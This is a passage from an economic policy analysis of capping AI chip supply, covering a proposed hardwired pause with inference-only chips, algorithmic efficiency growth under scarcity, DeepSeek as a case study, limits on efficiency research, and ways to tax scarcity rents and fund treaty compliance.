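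The separation is useful to a regulator who mainly fears new models, but it is less reassuring if running existing models is also dangerous. *The Closing Window* would let people run today's models freely, but it says that if developers created catastrophically dangerous ones, governments would have to monitor even small clusters able to run them. Sixteen gaming cards, equivalent to only about three H100s, would then matter.

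### The hardwired pause

A proposal from October 2026 would build this separation into the hardware. More than two dozen researchers, from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus, and three members of the group set out the argument in an article for Mint. The plan has four main parts:

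- Factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models, for about ten years.
- They make inference-only chips instead. These run existing models efficiently but restrict operations that training needs, and designers could make them run only approved models.
- Governments register existing training-capable chips, check that nobody is training on them, and phase them out once enough inference-only chips are available.
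- The United States and China both take part, and each can verify that the other is complying.

Internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training-capable chips for declared research.

The start-up Taalas already makes an extreme kind of inference-only chip, the HC1, which has one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, permanently built into its circuits. It needs no HBM or advanced packaging. Taalas claims it is 74 times as fast for each user as Nvidia's H200, though AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had independently tested this. The model has 8 billion parameters, so at the same density a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips, or about two silicon wafers. At present a customer risks owning an obsolete model within months, but a pause on new models would remove most of that risk.

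A permitted substitute would probably lower scarcity rents a good deal, once factories could make enough of it. Suppose an ordinary chip would sell for $30,000 without a cap, and an inference-only chip does 80 percent as much work in running models. If the inference-only chip costs $24,000, buyers will pay at most $30,000 for an ordinary chip to run models, so the rent disappears. If it costs $32,000, they will pay up to $40,000, and the rent can reach $10,000. The price of chips for forbidden training could still rise, since violators would have no legal substitute.

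Switching to inference-only chips could be expensive. Scher and Thiergart estimate that they would take one to four years to develop. If production of ordinary chips stopped at once, a stock of 20 million chips that each last five years would shrink to 12 million after two years. With an elasticity of 1, rents would then be 1.7 times their uncapped level if demand didn't grow, and 6.7 times if it doubled each year. Governments could wait to stop production until the new chips were ready, but there would then be more training-capable chips to phase out.

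Some of the rent might also move from chips to models. If an inference-only chip cost $20,000 to make and a buyer would pay $50,000 for the work it did, the owner of the only approved model could charge up to $30,000 for its use. The article in Mint concedes that frontier developers "could become privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevent it. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics of a slowdown in general have the same worry. Approving several competing models would reduce this risk.

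Critics could also doubt that the chips would be unable to train models. Scher and Thiergart warn that people could adapt some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training with little effort. Future designs would have to be deliberately bad at training, and owners would work hard to get around that. A chip with a fixed model avoids most of this problem, but nobody can correct or replace the model without making a new chip, according to ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*. If users found a serious flaw in an approved model, they would have to accept it or scrap the hardware. A chip that accepts any approved model would be easier to fix, but its lock would have to withstand attack for ten years.

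Another objection is that existing models help people develop their successors, as *AI breakout time* argues. Holliday answers that inference-only chips would stop a model from training a new one just as they would stop a person. That addresses training, but models could still help researchers find better training methods to use on hidden chips or after the pause. The group accepts that the pause could last a decade or more only if training methods don't become efficient too quickly.

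Old training-capable chips are probably the plan's greatest weakness in its first years. Fithian says training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary use. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner if computing power keeps growing during a pause, which is why the phase-out matters. If available training capacity doubled every year, a run that takes ten months at first would take about five weeks after three years. Under the hardwired pause, that capacity would shrink instead if governments had found nearly all the old chips.

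Governments could act sooner with existing hardware. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests temporarily requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. This would not reduce the supply of chips, but companies could return to training as soon as the rule lapsed or inspectors weren't watching.

### A wide or a narrow definition

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, expects that governments could stop the growth of AI computing "with minimal impact on consumer hardware". A narrow definition that left out gaming cards would be a serious gap in a treaty with a low training limit, but a minor one if the limit were high. A 5090 gaming card does about a fifth as many calculations per second as an H100 at a precision common in training. By the earlier formula, a 100-day run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations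 would need about 1,450 of these cards, worth about $10 million at October's price, and perhaps twice as many if slow connections wasted half their time. A run at 10^27 would need at least 1.45 million, more than the million or so that Chinese companies bought in a year.

A wide definition would close the gap but raise prices for people who have nothing to do with AI. If a gaming card used a fifth as much quota as an AI chip, and the scarcity rent were $20,000 per AI chip, the quota would add $4,000 to the price of a card that originally listed for $2,000. Regulators would also have to track millions of small owners.

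Regulators could instead require makers to alter consumer chips. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten objects to doing this to phones and laptops because it would restrict what people may do with their own computers. The alterations may also fail. Nvidia put a lock against cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards in 2021, and miners had fully bypassed it by the following year.

For larger chips, regulators could borrow from the Montreal Protocol, which weighted each gas by the damage it did. If each chip used quota in proportion to its processing power and memory speed, a designer would gain little by making a chip slightly weaker. Regulators would still need a lower cutoff to exempt ordinary computers, and manufacturers would design products to fall just below it. But ten weak chips are harder to train on than one strong chip, so a low cutoff would make the chips that escape the cap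 less useful for training. Regulators would also need to revise the cutoff quickly. The United States took a year to close the loophole that allowed sales of the A800 and H800, and buyers could keep using the chips they bought in that time.

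## Efficiency gains induced by scarcity

A cap limits the number of chips, but what a developer can do with them also depends on its software and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual way to combine the two:

effective computing power = computing power × efficiency

Efficiency here means how much less computing a given result takes than in a base year. Suppose governments freeze the stock of chips and efficiency triples each year. After two years, the same chips do nine times the work, and a model that once took 10,000 H100s to train takes about 1,100.

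Only the part of that growth caused by scarcity would count as leakage. Most of the growth would have happened without a cap, because efficiency would have improved anyway. But a regulator who fears powerful models has to worry about all of it.

### How fast efficiency is growing

The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, is that efficiency triples each year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and measures how much computing developers needed to pre-train a model to a given level. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

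Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about six times a year. Their main difficulty was that old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. They therefore fitted one scale to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Putting every model on one scale made it possible to estimate how the computing needed for a given capability fell over time.

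MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It uses only models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability level with less training computing than any earlier model, and fits a trend line for each level. The computing needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average that uses the author's own weights. Unlike the 2024 estimate, these figures include post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. A commenter on the paper's full version thinks these figures are too high.

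"Catch-up" progress is a fall in the computing needed to match a capability that an earlier model has already reached. Some of it comes from training small models on the output of large ones. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computing. If a cap stopped developers from making larger models, they could train small ones only on the output of the large models that already exist, and this kind of progress would probably slow.

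| Estimate | Yearly gain | Effective power of a frozen stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, pre-training only | 3× | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | 6× | 36× |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 100× (4× to 2,500×) |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16× to 60× | 256× to 3,600× |

The last column assumes that past rates would continue under a freeze, which is doubtful. Those rates are also poorly known. Epoch AI found published estimates of annual gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The estimates vary so much because companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for training, and the trend lines often rest on a handful of models. Some trend lines imply an implausible 30,000-fold gain a year. Models trained to do well on benchmarks may also be less useful than their scores suggest. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much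 more precise than "several times a year."

Even at the lowest of these central estimates, efficiency gains would soon weaken a limit on training. By the earlier calculation, a 100-day run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty takes about 290 H100s. The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. If efficiency tripled each year, it would take about two years and eight months before those 16 could train an equally capable model in the same 100 days. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, it would take 19 months.

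### Whether scarcity causes the gains

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economic historians have used this idea to explain why British manufacturers adopted the spinning jenny quickly while French ones, who paid lower wages, did not.

Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, showed that scarcity can also discourage innovation. Scarce labor makes labor-saving machines more attractive, but it also leaves fewer workers to use a new technology, which makes the technology less profitable to develop. He found that scarcity encourages innovation if the new technology lowers the value of an additional worker, and discourages it if the technology raises that value.

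A cap on chips would give the industry as a whole more reason to seek efficiency only if the price elasticity of demand for computing is below 1. A 1 percent efficiency gain is worth about 1 percent of what companies spend on chips, or $3 billion in the earlier example of an uncapped market of $300 billion a year. If the elasticity is 0.5, capping supply at half the quantity companies would otherwise buy raises spending to $600 billion and the value of the gain to $6 billion. If the elasticity is 2, the same cap lowers spending to $212 billion and the value of the gain to $2.1 billion. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether the elasticity is below 1.

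Energy is the best-measured comparison for chip scarcity. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to study how fuel prices affected invention. Inventors responded quickly at first, with solar energy patents rising from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. Across 11 technologies, a 10 percent rise in energy prices increased patenting by about 3.5 percent in the long run (an elasticity of 0.354). Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, found that more than half of this effect came within five years, and that new technology accounted for about a third of the change in energy use after a price change. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found nearly the same response in 18 OECD countries, where a 10 percent rise in energy prices led to 3.4 percent more green innovations.

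Even an elasticity of 0.354 can have a large effect, because efficiency gains compound. Suppose the elasticity of demand for chips is 0.5, so that a cap removing 29 percent of them doubles the price. At Popp's elasticity, efficiency research would eventually grow by 28 percent. If progress sped up in proportion, efficiency would grow fourfold a year instead of threefold. The extra efficiency would make up for the missing chips in a little over a year, after which leakage would exceed 100 percent.

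That calculation probably overstates the effect of scarcity on efficiency. Popp found diminishing returns, with energy patents peaking in the late 1970s even though prices kept rising until 1981. AI researchers may also already be working on efficiency about as hard as they can, because computing is one of their employers' largest costs.

The form of the cap would affect what people invented. Popp writes that US rules once required most new coal plants to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made the equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur, until tradable permits rewarded plants for removing more. Similarly, a cap on the number of chips would encourage designers to make each chip more powerful, while a cap on total processing power would leave software as the main way to get more done under the cap.

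### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity causing efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US export controls gave Chinese developers a strong incentive to economize, and that DeepSeek responded by matching leading models at a fraction of their cost. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it trained on 2,048 H800s, describes several ways of saving computing:

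- A mixture-of-experts design divides the model into many parts and uses only a few for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time.
- Latent attention compresses the notes a model keeps on the text so far, which saves memory.
- Much of the arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones.
- The chips exchange data while they calculate, so they spend less time waiting for each other.

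The last method is the best evidence that the controls mattered, because the other methods would save money on any chip. DeepSeek's engineers later explained that they had designed V3's training around the H800's slowed connection to other chips.

DeepSeek has also said it was short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its late 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to having less training compute. Efficient methods evidently had not made up for the whole shortage.

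DeepSeek would probably have made many of the same efficiency gains without the export controls. Efficiency was already tripling each year between 2012 and 2023, and the controls began only in October 2022. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models before then. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google, which faced no export controls, cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24 operations, close to the 4 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used for R1, according to figures Scher and colleagues cite.

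V3 was also close to the trend. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train. With a threefold yearly efficiency gain, an equally capable model should have taken about 3 × 10^24 operations 21 months later, which is what V3 took. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the threefold trend. With a sixfold yearly gain, however, a GPT-4 equivalent would have needed less than a third of V3's computing.

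Bornstein and Bedi say only that the controls "arguably" created the incentive to improve efficiency. They cite analyses by Shivakumar and colleagues and by the research institute MERICS, but don't compare restricted developers with those who could buy chips freely. A convincing study would compare how much efficiency improved at companies that lost access to chips and at similar companies that didn't. Smuggling and overseas rentals would blur the comparison, because they gave some restricted companies access to chips anyway.

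DeepSeek's experience is also an imperfect guide to the effects of a global cap because its competitors abroad kept adding chips. DeepSeek could learn from models and methods that better-equipped companies had already tested. If everyone's supply were capped, there would be fewer such results to learn from.

### How much computing efficiency research needs

Researchers need chips to find out whether a new method works. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, but this excludes earlier experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. A cap would make such experiments more expensive, so it could slow efficiency research while making the results more valuable.

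How much a cap on chips would slow efficiency research depends on whether companies can use more researchers in place of chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments. If people and chips are good substitutes, hiring another 100 researchers helps almost as much as buying more chips. If each researcher needs 100 chips to be useful, the new staff add nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI companies. In one version of their model, people and computing substituted well for each other. In a second version, which took into account that experiments have to grow along with the leading models, they hardly substituted at all. The data were too limited to show which version was right.

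AI systems that do research would not remove the problem, because they run on chips too. Epoch AI discusses whether such systems could keep speeding up their own improvement without more hardware. Estimates of the returns to software research fall both above and below the level needed for this. A need for large experiments makes it less likely, although automated researchers might find ways around that need.

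Some methods work better at larger scale, so part of the measured progress may come from the growth of computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

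If the advantage kept growing at that pace, the usual 4.1-fold yearly growth in training computing would raise efficiency about 1.8-fold a year without any new ideas. A cap that froze the size of training runs would stop that part of the efficiency growth. However, the paper extrapolates to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most about 10^18. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training computing, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

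Small experiments would remain possible under any realistic cap, because one H100 can perform 10^18 operations in about 40 minutes. A cap would mainly stop researchers from checking whether a method that works in a small model still works in a large one. That would probably slow efficiency gains without ending them. I am more confident in this than in any particular rate, because nobody has observed AI research with a frozen stock of chips.

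### The effect on prices and rents

Efficiency gains have two opposite effects on the price of a chip. Each chip does more work, which makes it more valuable, but the additional work lowers the price that buyers will pay for each unit of it. With a fixed number of chips, a constant elasticity ε and a cap that still binds:

change in chip price = (change in efficiency)^(1 − 1/ε)

The table applies this to the earlier cap of 5 million chips, half of what buyers wanted at $30,000, when efficiency triples.

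| Elasticity | Chip price before | Chip price after | Scarcity rent before | Scarcity rent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $450 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| 2 | $42,400 | $73,500 | $62 billion | $217 billion |

If the elasticity is 0.5, a second tripling of efficiency would end the shortage. Fewer than 5 million chips could do all the work buyers were willing to pay for, so the price would return to $30,000 and the rent would disappear. If the elasticity is 2, efficiency gains raise the scarcity rent each year, which increases the reward for smuggling or secret production.

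The formula uses the elasticity of demand for computing, which tends to be lower than the elasticity of demand for AI services. Efficiency gains could therefore reduce the rent even if customers respond strongly to lower prices for those services.

CNAS observes that models have become more efficient without reducing total demand for computing, because growth in AI use has outweighed the savings. An elasticity above 1 would explain this, but it could also happen with a lower one, because models became more capable over the same years and people found new uses for them, so demand would have grown even at constant prices.

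By Acemoglu's condition, the same elasticity also determines whether scarcity encourages efficiency research. If the elasticity is below 1, it does, and the resulting efficiency gains reduce the rent. If it is above 1, efficiency gains increase the rent, but the cap weakens the industry's incentive to pursue them.

### Tightening the cap

Governments could lower the cap as efficiency improved. If efficiency tripled each year, they would have to cut the working stock by two thirds each year to keep effective computing power constant. Stopping production would not be enough. If 20 million chips each last five years, 16 million are still working a year after production ends, and they do as much as 48 million did before. Governments would have to switch off more than 9 million of them to return to the original level.

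Each chip still running would do three times the work. If demand for that work stayed the same, each chip would also earn three times the rent, so hiding one would become more profitable every year. Regulators also wouldn't know how much to cut, since a threefold gain would call for a reduction of two thirds and a sixfold gain for five sixths. The estimates concern training, so if efficiency at running existing models improved more slowly, cuts based on them would leave ordinary users with less than they had.

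Lowering the limit on training runs would spare those users, because it restricts how people may use chips rather than how many exist. But *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous training could eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, controlling computing power would no longer work.

### Restricting efficiency research

MIRI's draft would therefore restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues concede that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting only chips would let capabilities grow through better methods. They also fear that another discovery like the transformer could undermine the agreement with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

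Article VIII of the draft would restrict research on training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for them. It would also restrict research on training spread over unmonitored sites and on the design of more efficient AI chips. An international body would classify each kind of research as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that governments must monitor it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

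*Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It is broader. It would restrict improvements to the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", which includes cheaper ways to run existing models. If demand for computing is inelastic, those improvements would do the most to relieve a shortage, so restricting them would keep prices and rents high for permitted users. The narrower text would avoid some of this effect, but its boundary would be hard to draw because some improvements, such as mixture-of-experts designs, make a model cheaper both to train and to run.

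Enforcement would rely on interviews, checks on where researchers work, auditors placed in high-risk organizations, and protected informants. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work. Governments that want to monitor 5,000 people can do so. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware could escape notice.

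Secret research would also pay well under a cap. For a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing, a 10 percent efficiency gain is worth $5 billion a year. By the rule used earlier for chip plants, if the chance of detection were 10 percent, deterring even one year of such gains would require a penalty above $50 billion. Inspectors can't detect a new idea by counting missing wafers or memory. They would have a better chance of catching a company when it used the idea, because the draft lets them rerun declared work and restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods.

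Governments and scientists have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person discovered it, and export rules limited private work on cryptography until 1996. Biologists agreed in 1975 not to attempt certain genetic experiments. But it is legally unsettled whether the US government may suppress privately created knowledge. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI companies would have far more money at stake than that magazine did, and would probably challenge a ban on efficiency research in court.

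## Taxing the scarcity rents and paying for compliance

Suppose a cap allows 10 million chips a year, and each sells for $60,000 and costs $35,000 to supply, including an ordinary return on investment. The scarcity rent is $25,000 per chip, or $250 billion a year. For comparison, Baranovsky (2026), in *Charted*, puts US customs duties on all goods at $317.8 billion for fiscal 2026, before refunds. A government that collected even part of the rent could pay for inspections many times over, and might have enough left to pay other countries to comply.

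The $250 billion depends heavily on the elasticity of demand and on what chips really cost. The table keeps the cap at 10 million and assumes buyers would take about 17 million chips a year at $35,000. The last column shows the rent that tax officials would see if companies claimed a cost of $45,000.

| Elasticity | Price per chip | True rent | Rent if companies claim a cost of $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
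| 0.5 | $102,900 | $679 billion | $579 billion |
| 1 | $60,000 | $250 billion | $150 billion |
| 2 | $45,800 | $108 billion | $8 billion |

Each $1,000 of exaggerated cost per chip hides $10 billion of rent from the tax. A company could exaggerate its costs by, for example, overpaying a foreign affiliate for a design license. Such exaggeration matters most when demand is elastic, because the rent is then a small share of the price.

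If officials instead guessed the cost too low, at $25,000, and taxed away everything above it, makers would lose $10,000 on each chip and stop production. A 70 percent tax on the same excess would still leave them $500 a chip above their true costs. A rate well below 100 percent is therefore a sensible precaution when nobody outside the companies knows the costs.

### Four ways to collect the rent

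A government could auction the quotas, charge a fixed amount per chip, tax excess profits, or own part of the producers. The table shows how much revenue each method would raise if demand were weaker or stronger than expected, assuming output stays at the cap.

| Method | Weak demand (price $50,000) | Expected demand ($60,000) | Strong demand ($80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive auction | $150 billion | $250 billion | $450 billion |
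| Charge of $15,000 per chip | $150 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| 80% tax on excess profits | $120 billion | $200 billion | $360 billion |
| 20% public share | $30 billion | $50 billion | $90 billion |

Officials don't need to know the cost to run an auction, because bidders work it out themselves, but the auction does need real competition. If the highest losing bidder could earn only $15,000 on a chip, quotas would sell for $15,000 and the winners would keep $100 billion of the expected rent. This could easily happen with a designer as dominant as Nvidia.

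A charge per chip is the easiest to run, since inspectors have to count chips anyway. The American tax on CFCs worked similarly. But the government has to choose the amount in advance. A charge of $25,000 would take all of the expected rent, but if weak demand held the price to $50,000, makers could not cover the charge. They would cut output until the price reached $60,000. At an elasticity of 1, they would then sell about 8.3 million chips.

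Revenue from an excess-profits tax would rise and fall with the price of chips, but officials must decide what counts as excess. Nvidia is already very profitable without a cap, so taxing all profit above a normal return would take a good deal of its monopoly markup along with the scarcity rent, which some people would welcome but is a different policy. A rate of 80 percent would also weaken the incentive to avoid waste, because each $1 million a company wasted would reduce its after-tax profit by only $200,000. The tax's advantage over a charge or an auction, which apply only to new chips, is that if it covered cloud companies, it could also reach their windfall on chips they already owned.

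With a public share, a government receives its part of the rent as dividends. Taiwan's government already owns about 6 percent of TSMC through a development fund. A government would have to buy its shares before anyone expected the cap, or demand them in return for quota. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent rent of $250 billion a year is worth $2.5 trillion, so once investors expected the cap, a fifth of the companies would cost $500 billion more than before. A government that bought then would be paying in advance for all the rent it later collected. It would also be regulating companies whose profits it shared.

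### Smuggling and off-the-books sales

None of these methods changes what a buyer pays, as long as the government takes no more than the rent. The price settles where buyers want exactly 10 million chips, so a seller who raised it to pass on the tax would have unsold chips. Taxing the rent therefore does not reduce smuggling. If a chip sells legally for $60,000 and a forbidden buyer would pay $75,000 for it, both prices stay the same after the tax.

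A tax can make off-the-books sales more attractive to companies that hold quota. If the charge is $20,000 per chip, a maker that hides a permitted chip and sells it at the legal price keeps that $20,000, whereas it would gain nothing by doing this if the quota were free. If makers hid 1 percent of the permitted chips, the government would lose $2 billion a year. Production might also exceed the cap, because a plant that recorded a good chip as scrap could use the same quota again.

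A tax on profits gives sellers a reason to understate their prices. A buyer could pay $50,000 on the invoice and another $10,000 to the seller's affiliate abroad, which would save the seller $8,000 in tax at a rate of 80 percent. Checks on wafers and memory would not catch this, since the chip itself is legal and declared.

The revenue could still reduce smuggling if the government spent some of it on enforcement. One percent of $250 billion is $2.5 billion, about 45 times the $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcing export controls.

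### The American charge on chip sales to China

The United States already takes a share of revenue from some AI chip sales, though only from sales to China and without capping output. In August 2025, President Trump reportedly agreed with Nvidia and AMD that they would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chips sold to China, according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*. Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20s by that November, according to Game Industry Library (2025), so its 15 percent would have been about $7.5 million. AMD sold about $390 million of its MI308 chips to China in the fourth quarter, 15 percent of which is just under $60 million.

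The agreement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When Trump decided in December to allow sales of the H200 for a 25 percent share, his administration turned the payment into a tax on imports, which Jacobs, in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*, describes as converting a political bargain into law. It works in three steps:

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test samples in the United States before export. The chips therefore have to enter the country.
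2. They pay a 25 percent duty when they enter. The proclamation that created it, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centers, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses.
3. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they send abroad again, a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules this out.

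The legal basis is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, but section 232 duties continued. The Treasury refunded $134 billion in customs duties from May to September, apparently in large part because of the ruling. A government that had already spent such money on payments to other countries would have struggled to pay the refunds.

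The January rule also bars a company from sending China more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. At the reported price of $27,000, a 25 percent duty would be $6,750 a chip, or $5.3 to $6.8 billion in total.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, so you would expect the limit to create a scarcity rent. Yet the $27,000 price was lower than the $30,000 to $34,000 that American online sellers charged. Perhaps Nvidia chose to charge less than buyers would pay, or many of the orders weren't firm. Beijing let in very few chips, so the limit's effect on prices was never tested.

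Nvidia had no revenue from H200 sales to China as of May, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*. In July, the official in charge of US export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Washington allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

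Sales of H200s to China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to July. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that this figure covers all Hopper products, not only the H200. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Kress's November 17 announcement of the halt, for which she gave no reason.

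The government doesn't appear to have published how much duty it collected. 25% of Nvidia's reported sales in those two quarters would be at most about $820 million. The total could be higher, because importers owe the duty when a chip enters the United States, whether or not a customer ever receives it. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. If they all passed through the United States at $27,000 each, the duty on them was about $4 billion. But they would have been worth $16 billion, several times Nvidia's reported sales, so either Nvidia still owned most of them or the count is too high.

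The American charge is a poor guide to how much a government could collect under a cap, because it applied to an older chip that sold at about the ordinary price. The large premiums were on banned B300s and went to smugglers and dealers. But the charge shows that a government can tax a chip made abroad by requiring it to pass through the government's own territory, and that the revenue can disappear if the buyer's government blocks the purchases.

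### When a country would stay in the agreement

A country gains from leaving a cap if it can sell extra chips at the high price that everyone else's restraint has created. Payments from the rent, often called side payments, could offset this. A country has reason to comply if:

s × R + B > G

Here *R* is the total rent, *s* is the country's share of it, *B* is the value of its other benefits from staying, and *G* is what it would gain by leaving, minus any penalties.

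Suppose a country makes no AI chips but could make 2 million a year outside the agreement. If it left, world supply would rise to 12 million, and at an elasticity of 1 the price would fall to $50,000. The country would earn $15,000 on each chip, or $30 billion a year. If it gets 10 percent of the rent for staying, it receives $25 billion a year, so it gains by staying only if the agreement's other benefits are worth more than $5 billion to it. With 15 percent it receives $37.5 billion, which is more than it would earn by leaving.

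Its departure would cost the others far more than it gained. The rent on the original 10 million chips would fall by $100 billion, so the governments that share this rent could pay the country $30 billion or more and still come out ahead. (Chip buyers would gain from the lower price, and would have no reason to contribute.)

Existing producers have a stronger bargaining position. A country whose plants made 8 million of the 10 million chips could keep $200 billion a year by refusing to hand over the revenue, even while staying within its quota. Other members would have to return nearly all of that to win its agreement, unless they could withhold equipment, memory or access to their markets.

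The payments also have to fit within the rent. If five countries each needed $60 billion, the scheme would fail with a rent of $250 billion because the payments would total $300 billion. The rent can also shrink, for example when efficiency improves and demand for computing is inelastic, so promising countries a percentage of the rent would be safer than promising a fixed sum.

The formula's weakest point is *G* for a country that wants chips for itself. A government that expected advanced AI to give it a decisive military lead would value that lead at more than $15,000 a chip. Money is therefore more likely to keep suppliers in the agreement than to keep the United States or China in it.

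### When to pay, whom to pay and who holds the money

A country paid in advance could take the money and leave the agreement, while a country paid afterward has to trust the others to pay. An escrow account addresses both problems. The paying governments deposit the year's money before the year begins, and a neutral holder releases it each quarter once inspectors confirm compliance.

Quarterly payments put little at stake at any one time. A country owed $25 billion a year would lose only $6.25 billion of money already earned if it left at the end of a quarter. If the holder instead kept back a fifth of each payment and released it only after five years of compliance, the country would have up to $25 billion waiting for it, on top of future payments. This resembles the bonds proposed earlier for chip plants, except that the country doesn't have to raise the money itself. The deterrent is only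 as strong as the inspections, since a country that expected to cheat undetected would expect to be paid in full.

Governments would also have to choose between paying those who could break the cap and paying those whom it hurts:

- **Producer states** can do the most damage by leaving, but some already profit through their companies. The Netherlands is an exception. ASML would lose orders and receive no quota, and it could equip plants outside the agreement, so paying the Dutch government might buy more compliance per dollar than almost anything else.
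- **Chip-poor states** have little power to exceed the cap, though some could host hidden data centers or forward smuggled chips. Paying for their customs officers and registers would be cheap. Many would also ask for compensation because AI services cost more, much as developing countries sought help with the cost of the refrigerant limits. That is a claim about fairness, and paying it would do less to prevent cheating.
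- **Workers and investors** could block the agreement at home. A year's pay of $100,000 for 100,000 displaced workers would cost $10 billion. Governments could also compensate companies for plants that the cap left idle. If a quarter of TSMC's planned $165 billion investment in Arizona stood unused, that would be about $41 billion, once. Compensation for lost growth would be unaffordable, given that Nvidia's then chief executive expected at least $1 trillion in sales of its two newest chip generations through 2027.

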